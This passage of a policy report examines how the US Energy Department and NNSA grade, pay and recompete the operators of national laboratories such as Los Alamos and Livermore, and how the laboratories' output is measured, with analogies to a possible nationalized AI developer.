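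Triad, the operator, therefore lost about $3.3 million, of which $1.1 million was for construction. Worker safety had little direct weight. It shared one objective with environmental protection, quality and waste, and that objective was one of seven under a goal worth 15 percent of the fee. But NNSA can limit the overall rating after a serious safety or security event. A government that nationalized an AI developer out of concern for safety would probably want to give safety more weight even in years without such an event.

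### How large the fees are

In fiscal 2014, the fee available to a contractor averaged 1.76 percent of its laboratory's budget from the Department of Energy, according to the 2015 Commission's report by Glauthier and colleagues. Los Alamos and Livermore, where fees had risen after NNSA put the contracts out to competition, accounted for almost half of the fees available across the 16 contractor-run laboratories.

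| Laboratory, fiscal 2014 | Total fee available | Share of budget | Part that depended on evaluation | Share of that part earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $63.4 million | 3.17% | $40.0 million | 0% |
| Livermore | $45.9 million | 3.83% | $27.6 million | 87% |
| Sandia | $28.1 million | 1.56% | $9.8 million | 81% |
| Idaho | $18.7 million | 1.70% | $18.7 million | 97% |
| Oak Ridge | $11.2 million | 1.02% | $11.2 million | 94% |
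| Argonne | $5.3 million | 0.88% | $5.3 million | 94% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | $4.5 million | 0.70% | $4.5 million | 93% |

The total fee can overstate the incentive. Almost two-thirds of Sandia's fee was a base amount that did not depend on the evaluation, so the part at stake was about half a percent of the budget. But the operator invests little of its own money in a laboratory, and a few million dollars a year may matter a good deal to the people at a university or company who manage the contract.

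### The Los Alamos fee cut

The system's largest test came after a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico in February 2014. NNSA paid the operator, Los Alamos National Security, $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million for fiscal 2014. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) that the department had declared a "first-degree performance failure." Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an advocacy group critical of the laboratory, wrote in *More WIPP Fallout* that this category covered damage or cleanup costs above $2.5 million.

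The operator earned none of its award fee, and NNSA also cut its fixed fee. A fixed fee therefore does not protect an operator from being penalized for a serious failure.

NNSA refused the Los Alamos operator another year on its contract and took back a year it had already earned. Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015) reported a new end date of October 1, 2017, though the company stayed until Triad replaced it in 2018. It left eight years before the last award term it could have earned, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA*. The company could earn $63 million a year, so losing those years potentially cost it much more than losing one year's fee.

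The agency had previously waived some of the conditions for earning award terms. Congress then required it to report any waiver to the committees that oversee its work and budget, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014) held that this effectively ended the waivers.

It is harder to show that the penalties changed how Los Alamos was run. In January 2005, NNSA had announced a major fee cut for the University of California, then the operator, over management failures at the laboratory (NNSA 2005). A new operator with a much larger fee took over in 2006, and the drum accident happened eight years later. Neither the earlier penalty nor the larger fee prevented it, though they may have prevented other failures. Defense Daily reports that NNSA thought safety improved a little under Triad, but by then the government had changed the operator as well as the fee.

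### How closely grades follow performance

Outside such disasters, grades differ little. In fiscal 2014, the operators of all ten Office of Science laboratories earned between 91 and 94 percent of their award fees, and seven of them earned 94 percent. NNSA's ratings for fiscal 2025, the latest published, were just as close. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* lists seven laboratories, plants and test sites whose operators earned between 89 and 92 percent. Sandia's operator earned 92 percent, according to NNSA's *National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), and Livermore's earned 91 percent.

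The size of the available award fee does not explain these scores. Livermore's operator earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors the laboratory. The operator of Los Alamos, which spends almost twice as much on research and development, could earn a little over half as much award fee and scored two points lower.

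Operators may receive similar grades because they are similarly good, and Los Alamos did have real successes in fiscal 2025. It helped produce the first B61-13 bomb a year early and delivered its first plutonium core approved for the stockpile almost three months early. But NNSA's evaluation for that year also describes problems that are hard to reconcile with the ratings. Many high-priority construction projects ran late and over budget, and NNSA criticized a "lack of urgency." It still concluded that construction had no significant issues, although its own definition of a significant issue includes a failure to meet contract requirements.

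The leadership rating is even more surprising. NNSA rated leadership "Excellent" and awarded 93 percent of that part of the fee, even though it described a lack of continuous management engagement and delays in telling its local staff about matters such as drone incursions. It also found that the operator's assurance systems were not consistently transparent enough to rely on.

The Office of Science's grades show a similar pattern. Argonne had several serious incidents with reactive chemicals, and it suspended waste shipments after mistakes in describing their contents, but it still received a B+ for safety. Fermilab discovered a projected budget gap of about $29 million in April 2025 and closed it by the end of the fiscal year. Its operator still earned 91 percent of its fee, forgoing roughly $350,000. Some problems are visible in the letter grades but not in the fees. The DOE Office of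 Science's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* shows a B, which is below expectations, for both leadership and business systems.

Auditors have questioned part of the evidence behind the grades. According to Glauthier and colleagues, the GAO criticized NNSA in 2015 for lacking a settled policy on assurance systems, which had led field offices to follow inconsistent procedures. Two operators with the same record could therefore face different standards of proof. The Office of Science uses GAO and inspector general reports as evidence for its own grades, and its contracting officers can reduce a fee based on those reports, depending on how serious the failure was.

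Fees tied to defined milestones can vary much more than fees based on general ratings. Exchange Monitor reports that the Savannah River Site's operator earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million for such milestones in fiscal 2025, although NNSA rated it "Very Good" overall. This is one contractor, and it was struggling with an unusually large construction project. Milestones are also easier to define for a building than for research with unpredictable results.

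### Fixed fees or money at risk

The 2015 Commission recommended replacing award fees with competitive fixed fees because it thought operators should be motivated mainly by public service, reputation and access to good scientists. AT&T, for example, ran Sandia for decades without a fee. The Commission argued that high fees made operators look like ordinary profit-seeking contractors, and that yearly grading encouraged laboratories to focus on meeting formal requirements. It accepted that an operator still needs some fee to cover its risks and the costs that the government will not repay, such as scholarships and part of some salaries.

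The Commission's example was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. NASA had replaced JPL's incentive fee with a fixed one about six years earlier. JPL staff told the Commission that the change had reduced bureaucracy, and that the laboratory's main incentive was the prospect of gaining or losing research funding from NASA. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from people who no longer had to go through the grading, and JPL's director was a member of the Commission. The Commission did not compare the laboratory's results before and after the switch.

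The threat of losing work also depends on whether the sponsor can send that work elsewhere. NASA can assign a spacecraft to another center, but NNSA has few places that can handle plutonium. A government with a single nationalized AI laboratory would be in a position similar to NNSA's.

The main argument for keeping money at risk is that it gives officials a penalty stronger than a complaint but milder than ending the contract. The Office of Science says it ties grades to fees, contract length and public report cards to motivate operators more effectively. Fermilab's operator lost about $1 million in fees for its performance in fiscal 2024, and the laboratory's grades for project management and leadership rose from C+ to B the next year. But a new contract took effect in January 2025, and it may have contributed as much to the better grades as the lost fee did. The Commission itself thought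 incentive fees could suit some production work. That complicates its advice for Los Alamos, which now makes plutonium cores as well as doing research.

The department did not adopt the recommendation. The Office of Science still pays according to its scores, and NNSA still uses award fees at all three weapons laboratories. At Los Alamos, the amount that depends on the yearly evaluation fell from $40 million in fiscal 2014 to $28.5 million in fiscal 2025. At Livermore it rose from $27.6 million in fiscal 2014 to an estimated $59.8 million in fiscal 2026.

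## Competing the contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore

The government can replace an operator as well as cut its fee. When a contract ends, the sponsor either extends it or opens it to competition, and the laboratory keeps working in the meantime. The government first held competitions for Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, from 2005 to 2007, and held another for Los Alamos in 2018.

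### What a new operator replaces

A new operator brings its own director and senior managers. The parent organizations, the fee, the pension plan, the operator's taxes and the board that supervises the director may also change. The site, equipment, mission and most of the staff stay.

The biggest change for staff may be in their benefits. People at Los Alamos were university employees only while the university held the contract, according to the University of California's *Issues Resolution Memo No. 27.3.1* (2007). When a private company took over in 2006, they had to leave the university's retirement plan. The memo treats the Department of Energy as legally responsible for the pension costs of former university employees at the laboratory, so the government still had to pay for these pensions after the university's contract ended. The department's agreement with the new company, *LANS Contract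 DE-AC52-06NA25396* (2017), has a clause of about 11 pages on workforce transition, pay, benefits and pensions, and one of less than a page on intellectual and scientific freedom.

Employees of a frontier AI developer could lose more in such a transfer, because much of their pay is in company shares and a government-owned laboratory has no shares to offer.

### Why the government asked for bids

For six decades the University of California and the government renewed their contracts without competition. Kiernan's *UC Looks for Payoffs from Weapons Labs* describes a five-year renewal for both laboratories that nearly doubled the university's management fee. The regents approved it 17 to 3. Without a rival bid, the government had no direct way to tell whether another operator would have charged less or managed better.

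The government put the Los Alamos contract out to bid after a series of security lapses and allegations of fraud and mismanagement. It was the first competition in the laboratory's 63-year history, according to the Associated Press' *University wins contract to run Los Alamos lab*. Congress extended the policy to other laboratories in its energy appropriations law for fiscal 2004, which required competitions for five laboratory contracts that had gone more than 50 years without one, including those for Livermore and Argonne.

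Some of the staff thought the competition was a mistake. Brad Holian, a Los Alamos physicist quoted by the American Physical Society's newsletter, APS (2006), said that other major laboratories had similar levels of safety and security, and he saw the competition as a drive to privatize. If Los Alamos was no worse than those laboratories, a new operator was unlikely to prevent further lapses.

### The bids of 2005 and 2007

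Two main teams competed for Los Alamos. The University of California joined with the engineering company Bechtel, BWX Technologies, and Washington Group International. Lockheed Martin (2005) announced a rival team with the University of Texas System and the engineering companies CH2M Hill and Fluor. Its candidate for laboratory director was C. Paul Robinson, who had led Sandia.

A government board spent five months evaluating the proposals and writing a report, according to Nextgov's *UC/Bechtel to manage Los Alamos* (2005). One official, Thomas D'Agostino, the acting head of NNSA's defense programs, then picked the winner, the University of California's team.

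Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* reported that many observers had expected Lockheed Martin to win. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* attributed the University of California's recovery largely to its corporate partners, who gave it a new management and financial structure. Many of the university's supporters also considered it stronger in research than the University of Texas. Lockheed Martin had a perceived conflict of interest because it already ran Sandia. A competition to run a nationalized AI laboratory could have the same problem, because most of the companies best qualified to run the laboratory would be its competitors.

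The winning team's company, Los Alamos National Security, took over in June 2006. Bechtel handled daily management and the university ran the science programs. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman insisted that the new contract was not a continuation of the previous one. But the new director, Michael Anastasio, came from Livermore, which the university also ran, so business management changed much more than scientific leadership. The contract ran for seven years, and Washington Technology (2005) reported 13 further one-year options.

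In May 2007 NNSA chose Lawrence Livermore National Security over a team led by the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. The winning company had the same four parents as the Los Alamos company, plus Battelle, and took over Livermore that October. The University of California had previously run both design laboratories alone. After the two competitions, it was still a partner in both, along with Bechtel.

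### What the change cost

The fullest account of the costs is the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), a committee study funded by the Department of Energy. NNSA told the committee that it had raised the fees substantially to attract industrial bidders. Much of the extra cost therefore went to making a competition possible.

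| | University of California alone | Joint ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, yearly fee | Less than $10 million | About $60 million |
| Livermore, yearly fee | Less than $10 million | About $40 million |
| New Mexico gross receipts tax at Los Alamos | Exempt | Payable |
| Retirement benefits | University plan | Private plan |

The fees varied from year to year. An appendix to the National Research Council study lists a fixed fee of about $22 million and a maximum award fee of $52 million at Los Alamos, for a possible total of $74 million. The equivalent total at Livermore was $42 million. At Sandia, where Lockheed Martin had kept the contract, the operator could earn about $25 million.

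The new company had to pay New Mexico's gross receipts tax, a tax on business revenue. The university had been exempt because it was a public institution. The tax took money from the laboratory's budget, but the money went to state and local governments, so it was not a loss to the public as a whole. The federal government also had to contribute $30 million to the employee pension funds at each laboratory.

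The committee estimated that the changes together cost each laboratory very roughly $100 million a year. That was about 6 percent of the $1.68 billion that Los Alamos received from the department for science and engineering in fiscal 2010, and about 9 percent of Livermore's $1.15 billion. The estimate is uncertain. George Miller, then Livermore's director, thought the change had raised overhead there by $130 million, while the committee put the increase at $70 million.

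The cost to taxpayers was probably smaller than the cost to the laboratories. Federal officials at Livermore told the committee that the government now paid less into the University of California's pension system, which offset a significant part of the higher fees and pension costs. The government did not pass those savings on to the laboratory.

Livermore also laid off more than 400 permanent employees in 2008, after reducing its temporary staff and asking for volunteers to leave. Many people at the laboratory blamed the new contract. The National Research Council replied that the fee increase, about $35 million in fiscal 2011, was too small a part of the budget to be the main cause of the laboratory's financial changes.

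But the fee was only one of the new costs. If an employee cost the laboratory a round $250,000 a year, $70 million would pay for 280 people and $130 million for 520. The contract change could therefore account for a large share of the layoffs. But budgets were also tight for other reasons, and nobody can say how many jobs Livermore would have cut under its old contract.

### Effects on research and morale

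Some presenters to the committee blamed the new contracts for management problems that made, or could make, research harder. The committee doubted this, because many of the most serious problems also occurred at Sandia, which had kept the same operator since 1993. Sandia is a useful comparison because NNSA oversaw it too, but the new contracts could still have made existing problems worse at the other two laboratories.

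Some current and former staff feared that managers would pursue the award fee at the expense of research. The committee asked repeatedly for specific examples and received none. Laboratory directors and senior NNSA officials said that the fee was not a strong motive, although people in their position would be unlikely to say otherwise. Typically 10 percent or less of the performance fee depended specifically on the quality of science and engineering, so a manager who wanted to maximize the fee would have had more reason to worry about operations than about research.

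The committee concluded that the contracts had hurt research mainly by leaving less money for it. It found no evidence that managers had biased their scientific decisions to earn the fee, but warned that research could deteriorate if fees rose too high or if the criteria for earning them discouraged experiments.

The effect on morale was clearer. Staff faced uncertainty during the competition and then an abrupt change of employer and benefits, and many believed the new contracts were not in their interest. Even so, the committee found them highly motivated and enthusiastic about their work, and few left. A senior scientist at Los Alamos put attrition at about 4 percent a year, and a Livermore manager estimated that turnover peaked at about 5 percent after the transition and layoffs.

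The evidence on recruitment was mixed. A Livermore manager who hired mainly computing specialists said that the share of candidates accepting offers had fallen from 98 percent to 80 percent, but the postdoctoral program at Los Alamos was larger than ever. These accounts all came from individual managers and scientists. The committee thought that the weak economy might be discouraging people from changing jobs, and some staff already mentioned competition from companies such as Google.

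### The 2018 award to Triad

The Los Alamos operator lost its remaining contract extensions because of the 2014 waste accident, and NNSA put the contract out to bid again. This is the best evidence that the government will use competition as a penalty even at a laboratory it cannot do without.

The penalty fell more heavily on Bechtel than on the University of California. In June 2018 NNSA awarded the next contract to Triad National Security, formed by the University of California, Texas A&M and Battelle. Bechtel had bid with Purdue University and lost. The University of California had now helped run Los Alamos under three successive arrangements, and the government had chosen to end the first two.

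Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) valued the new contract at $2.5 billion a year for five years, with up to five one-year extensions. Battelle brought Triad its experience helping to manage five other national laboratories. Nobody protested the award, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*, so Triad could take over that autumn.

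Triad's three parents are all nonprofit or public institutions, but industrial companies stayed at Los Alamos. Leone (2022), in *LANL prime is latest to have entire option package picked up*, lists Fluor, a member of the losing team in 2005, among Triad's "integrated industry subcontractors." New Mexico usually exempts nonprofits from its gross receipts tax, but the laboratory's operator still had to pay it because the state changed the law in 2019 to cover nonprofits that run national laboratories.

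The fee appears to have shrunk relative to the laboratory's budget. The Regents of the University of California's *National Laboratories Committee* (2026) records that Triad earned 94 percent of its available fee for fiscal 2025. If that figure includes the fixed fee, the $3.3 million that Triad lost implies a total of around $55 million. That is a little less than the $63.4 million available to the previous operator in fiscal 2014, and the laboratory's budget has grown a great deal since then.

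Nonprofit parents have no shareholders, but they still have a financial interest in keeping the contract. The University of California expected a net share of about $33 million from Los Alamos and Livermore for 2026, according to the Regents of the University of California's *Allocation of LLC Fee Income to Be Expended in Fiscal Year 2026–27* (2026). It planned to spend $8.1 million of this on overseeing its interests at the two laboratories and $3.6 million mainly on staff compensation that the government does not reimburse. It planned to put another $10.7 million into a fund for capital and campus projects.

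In December 2022 NNSA exercised all five of Triad's option years at once, as it announced in *NNSA announces extension of terms for Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022). Leone counted this as the third such block extension at a weapons site that year. The extension gave Triad and its staff more certainty, but NNSA lost the chance to decide each year whether Triad should stay. The Department of Energy's July 2026 contract list still shows the contract ending on October 31, 2028, with no options left.

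### Pantex and Y-12

NNSA has also used competition to reorganize its sites. It combined the contracts for two weapons factories: the Pantex Plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads, and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which makes uranium components. In January 2013 it awarded the joint contract to Consolidated Nuclear Security, a company led by Bechtel. NNSA expected the merger to save more than $3 billion over a decade.

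Losing bidders protested, and the GAO upheld part of their case because NNSA had not properly assessed the savings each team proposed, even though savings were a main purpose of the merger. Consolidated Nuclear Security did not take over until July 2014, almost 18 months after the original award.

The attempt to replace it went worse. NNSA chose a joint venture of Fluor and Amentum for a new joint contract worth up to $28 billion over ten years, and losing bidders protested again. NNSA canceled the award and announced that it would extend the Bechtel-led company's contract (Exchange Monitor, *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites*). It had to keep the sites running with temporary arrangements, including a two-month extension with four one-month options (*NNSA issues short-term contract extension to CNS*).

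NNSA then separated the two sites. A new company, PanTeXas Deterrence, took over Pantex in November 2024, and Consolidated Nuclear Security kept Y-12. NNSA evidently no longer thought the promised savings were large enough to justify having one operator for both factories, though the separation does not prove that the savings failed to appear.

### When the government competes a contract now

The case for competition is that it gives the government a choice of contractors. In 2005 the prospect of losing Los Alamos made the University of California bring in industrial managers, which it had not done in the previous 60 years. A sponsor that never holds a competition can only complain, cut the fee or intervene more in the work.

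Bidders bear part of the cost of a competition. For fiscal 2026–27, the Regents of the University of California set aside $2.1 million to compete for the contract to run the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research, a federally funded center in Maryland. They reserved another $1.25 million for legal challenges and other expenses after the award, and $1.65 million to look for other laboratories to manage. These sums are small compared with the fees at Los Alamos or Livermore, but they could deter a university from bidding for a laboratory that pays its operator only a few million dollars a year.

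Bidders may have more trouble finding experienced managers than money. Six of NNSA's eight operating contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. In *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, NNSA argues that simultaneous competitions make it hard for bidders to find qualified leaders and take up a great deal of federal officials' time. It now aims to hold one competition every other year. Its provisional schedule puts the next Los Alamos competition in fiscal 2038, about a decade after Triad's contract ends. Extending the contract that long would require an analysis of the alternatives and the energy secretary's approval.

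Competition could also make operators more cautious, since they might lose the contract after a visible failure. The National Research Council found growing aversion to risk at the weapons laboratories, but it blamed NNSA's declining trust and increasingly detailed control. Staff needed approval even to work at home or buy office supplies. The effects of competition and this oversight would be hard to separate.

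Competitions are rare in practice. Of the 16 contractor-run laboratories on the Department of Energy's July 2026 list, nine last had one before 2010. A tenth, SLAC, has no competition on record, and Stanford University has run it since 1962. When competitions are held, incumbents often keep the contract. Fermilab's contract went to a new company in 2024, but that company's parents, the University of Chicago and a consortium of universities, had also owned the previous operator.

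To extend a contract without competition, officials have to explain why they expect no better offer. NNSA's *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition* (2024) for Livermore concluded that a new operator would probably increase costs and risks, and that competition would not meaningfully improve performance or cost. The extension lasts until September 2031, with an option for one more year, and NNSA valued it at about $26.2 billion. NNSA may be right, and the transitions of 2006 and 2007 support its concern about costs. But it made its prediction without seeing a rival bid, and a similar argument could justify almost any extension.

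The Office of Science also kept the existing operator at Argonne. In July 2026 the department signed a new five-year contract with UChicago Argonne, the University of Chicago's company, which has held the lab's contract since 2006. Bennet (2026) reports in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that the new contract took effect on October 1.

An operator with good performance ratings may still have to compete for its contract. Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a university consortium, has managed the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) since 1992. The institute runs science fellowships and a radiation emergency center, and it said in its notice of an earlier contract extension that it has typically received high marks. In September 2026 the department nevertheless invited other organizations to express interest in running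 it (Jamison, 2026, *DOE Opens Competition for ORISE Management Contract*). The current contract, worth $1.39 billion, runs until September 2027. ORISE is not a federally funded research and development center, and its fellowship programs are probably easier to transfer to a new operator than a weapons laboratory.

A competition can prolong an incumbent's stay. NNSA had planned to award a new contract for the Savannah River Site in 2026. In August it was still evaluating the bids, so it used its last contract option to keep the current operator until September 2027, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion, according to *NNSA Exercises Option for Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC* (2026).

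## Measuring what the laboratories produce

Officials grade an operator, and renew or end its contract, largely on their own judgment of the laboratory. People outside the department have to judge a laboratory by what it produces. Counts of papers, patents, prizes and users are easy to find, but each covers only part of the work, and most come from the laboratories or their sponsor.

### Papers, prizes and patents

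Papers record a laboratory's open research. The National Laboratory Directors' Council's *Value of the DOE National Laboratories* (2020) reports more than 14,000 papers a year across the 17 laboratories, and 456 "highly cited" papers since 2019. Citations show that other researchers used a paper, but fields differ too much in how often they cite for raw counts to be a sound basis for ranking a particle physics laboratory against a materials laboratory. Paper and citation counts both exclude classified research, and they barely reflect the instruments and computer programs that people elsewhere used in their own papers.

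The directors also credit laboratory scientists with 118 Nobel Prizes. Unlike a count of papers, a prize identifies work that specialists consider important, but it may come decades later. Physicists from Los Alamos detected the neutrino in 1956, and Frederick Reines received a Nobel Prize for it in 1995, long after moving to a university. The total is therefore poor evidence of how well the laboratories work now.

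Patents require an examiner to find an invention new enough, while licenses show that somebody wanted to use it. According to the Department of Energy's *Report on Technology Transfer Activities* (2016), the department's laboratories and other sites disclosed 1,588 inventions, received 822 patents and had 5,861 active licenses in fiscal 2014. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *2025 Innovation Report now available for download* reports nearly 300 inventions, 73 patents and 27 licensed technologies.

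A minor invention adds as much to these counts as a major one. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) describes a 1990s agreement under which Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices put $250 million over three years into research at Livermore and two other laboratories. The aim was to print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Manufacturers now make the most advanced chips that way, but the project was only one entry in a count of research agreements.

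The laboratories often cite their R&D 100 awards, which the trade magazine R&D World gives each year to 100 new technologies. *Presenting the 2026 R&D 100 Awards Winners* (Buntz, 2026) lists national laboratories as the main entrant for 51 of the winners and companies for 21. Oak Ridge had 18. The winners include a Los Alamos neutron detector and a dishwasher that Oak Ridge developed with Samsung. About two-thirds of the 149 finalists won, and the entrants supplied the product descriptions. Companies also need the awards less than laboratories do, because they can prove a product's worth by selling it.

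Even the number of awards varies by source. Oak Ridge claims 20 in its report for 2025, while R&D World's *2025 R&D 100 award winners* lists 17. The laboratory may have included awards it shared with other entrants.

### Outside users and nuclear weapons

Some laboratories mainly provide equipment for other people's research, such as X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers. The DOE Office of Science has 27 facilities with such equipment, which nearly 39,000 people use each year. Researchers who publish their results can generally use them for free. Counting users gives the laboratory credit for work that would otherwise appear only in a university's record.

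The DOE Office of Science (2025) counts people who work remotely and people who use a facility's data as users, so a user may never have visited the laboratory. EMSL's *User and Proposal Statistics* (2026) lists 599 users in fiscal 2025 for EMSL, a center for molecular and environmental science at Pacific Northwest, of whom 76 worked on site. The host laboratory's own staff accounted for 152 of the users and industry for 13. The total also counts someone who ran experiments for months the same as someone who used one set of data.

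For the three weapons laboratories, the most important product is confidence that nuclear weapons will work. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. The laboratories' directors now report each year on the condition of the weapons, using simulations, inspections of aging parts and smaller experiments. Livermore, for example, used a fusion experiment to help certify that the W87-1, a new missile warhead, would work after exposure to effects such as radiation from another nuclear explosion (Brunton 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

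No count measures this work well. The number of certified warheads would be the same whether or not the experts' confidence was justified. The laboratory that designed a warhead also takes the lead in judging it. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's conclusions, which is a real check, but neither can compare its predictions with a full nuclear test of a new design.

### Dividing output by budget

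A large laboratory should produce more than a small one, so a fair comparison has to adjust for research budget. Jaffe and Lerner collected licensing figures for 13 Energy Department laboratories in 1997. Livermore earned $2.118 million from licenses on a research budget of about $563 million, or roughly $3,760 per million dollars of research. Idaho earned only $358,000, but on a budget of about $63 million, or about $5,700 per million.

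The following table gives six of the laboratories, with each one's rank among the 13 in parentheses.

| Laboratory, 1997 | New licenses | License income | Licenses per $100 million of research | Income per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 59 (1st) | $1,300,000 (3rd) | 9 (7th) | $1,980 (5th) |
| Livermore | 19 (5th) | $2,118,000 (1st) | 3 (9th) | $3,760 (4th) |
| Brookhaven | 40 (3rd) | $1,342,000 (2nd) | 18 (5th) | $6,040 (1st) |
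| Idaho | 16 (6th) | $358,000 (6th) | 25 (2nd) | $5,700 (2nd) |
| Savannah River | 5 (joint 8th) | $21,000 (10th) | 29 (1st) | $1,220 (8th) |
| Los Alamos | 4 (10th) | $379,000 (5th) | 1 (12th) | $670 (9th) |

A different laboratory ranks first in each column, so an official could find a measure to praise or criticize almost any of them. Savannah River ranks first in licenses per research dollar with only five licenses, because its research budget was about $17 million. Los Alamos does badly on three of the four measures, but more than three-quarters of its research was for national security, and much of that could not be licensed.

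### Patenting after the reforms of the 1980s

Jaffe and Lerner's main study did more than rank the laboratories. Until 1980, the laboratories' operators received few patents and rarely granted exclusive licenses. Congress then made transferring technology to industry a mission of all federal laboratories, and in 1984 it gave contractor-operated laboratories many of the patent rights that universities had just gained. A 1989 law let these laboratories sign joint research agreements with companies.

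The economists Jaffe and Lerner matched thousands of patents to 23 of the department's research centers and tracked their patenting from 1981 to 1993. Successful applications rose from about 200 a year to more than 450, although inflation-adjusted research spending fell. After accounting for differences among the laboratories and their budgets, the economists estimated that patenting was about 50 percent higher starting in 1987, when the department began to take the reforms seriously.

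Universities had also started patenting more, but their newer patents were cited less often by later patents than their older ones had been, which suggests that universities were patenting weaker inventions. The laboratories' patents showed no such decline in citations. By 1993 the laboratories, which had started well behind universities, obtained about as many patents per research dollar. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the laboratories, because universities do more basic research, which leads to fewer patents.

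The laws applied to all the laboratories at about the same time, so the study had no similar laboratories under the old rules for comparison. The end of the Cold War may have pushed weapons scientists toward commercial work in the same years.

The findings about operators are weaker. University-run laboratories had almost twice as many patents as the others in a simple analysis that adjusted for research budget, type of research and breadth of work. But universities may have been running laboratories that would have patented more anyway. When Jaffe and Lerner tried to account for each laboratory's unmeasured characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also found no clear effect from changing the operator. Patent counts barely changed, although they had only 15 yearly observations from around the time of a change.

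In 1994 the department chose a team led by Lockheed to run the Idaho laboratory. Lockheed gave up several million dollars of its yearly fee in return for a share of license income, starting at 20 percent and rising to 35. The laboratory produced 22 new companies in the next three years, up from one in the three years to 1994. Lockheed's share of license income came to about $130,000 by the end of fiscal 1997, only a few percent of what it had given up. In 1998 the department decided to put the contract out to bid again. It rated Lockheed's work with industry highly but was dissatisfied with worker safety and a cleanup project. An operator can therefore improve the output that its contract rewards and still fail at other parts of the job.

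### Fusion ignition at Livermore

The National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The heated walls give off X-rays, which crush a pellet of two forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. On December 5, 2022, the reaction released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. The *gain*, or energy out divided by laser energy in, was therefore about 1.5. No controlled fusion experiment had achieved a gain above 1 before.

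Later shots yielded much more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 megajoules on April 7, 2025, when the gain reached 4.13. The 2025 record used the same target design as a shot that had produced only 5 megajoules earlier that year. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and more accurate laser delivery, which suggests that the results are sensitive to small flaws.

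These results are still far short of what a power plant would need. The gain is calculated from only the laser light that reaches the target, and producing that light takes roughly 300 megajoules of electricity. Even the record shot returned only about 3 percent of that.

Ignition took much longer than the government had planned. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* puts the facility's cost at $3.5 billion. The facility opened in 2009, and its first ignition campaign missed its 2012 goal. Livermore then spent another decade refining its targets, lasers and simulations, mostly with money from the weapons program, which wanted the data whether or not the pellet ignited. Few private investors would have waited that long after such a public failure.

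Depending on Congress for money also has drawbacks. Brunton, the facility's director, reports that late maintenance funding let debris damage the laser's optics, and that in early 2026 he had to limit shots temporarily to 1.9 megajoules, below the normal maximum of 2.2. The laboratory expected to recover only to 2.05 megajoules later that year. It also plans an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules, which could allow shots to release more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy, but the upgrade will not operate until 2032 even if the money arrives on time.

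### The Exascale Computing Project

An exascale computer can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. In 2016 the Energy Department started a project to prepare scientific software for such machines. They rely on graphics processors, which most of the department's programs could not use well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ECP Leadership Team Recognized with Secretary of Energy's Honor Award* (2025) describes the project as a seven-year, $1.8 billion collaboration among six laboratories. The department bought the computers separately.

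Heroux writes in *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2023) that the project supported about 1,000 people at laboratories, universities and companies. The department funded it like a construction project, with fixed milestones and regular comparisons of cost and progress. Six computer companies received more than $280 million for research on processors, networks and storage. They added money of their own and met all 267 of their milestones.

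The department also set numerical targets for the software. Eleven scientific programs were supposed to perform at least 50 times better on a chosen problem, and the project would pass if about half succeeded. *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025) reports that ten did. One, a simulation of particle accelerators, improved more than 500-fold over its 2016 version. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) says the work finished on time and under budget. Diachin directed the project, but outside specialists reviewed the technical results before a federal official approved them.

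In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to reach exascale speed on TOP500, the standard public ranking. The department had announced Aurora, at Argonne, for 2021, but the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility did not finish acceptance tests until December 2024. El Capitan, at Livermore, replaced Frontier as the world's fastest. The three machines held the top three places in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported that a Chinese machine took first place the following June, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same order for that November.

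| Machine | Site | Standard test, exaflops | Mixed-precision test, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | Argonne | 1.012 | 11.6 |

The mixed-precision test allows less exact arithmetic, as AI training does, and on that test LineShine falls from first to fourth.

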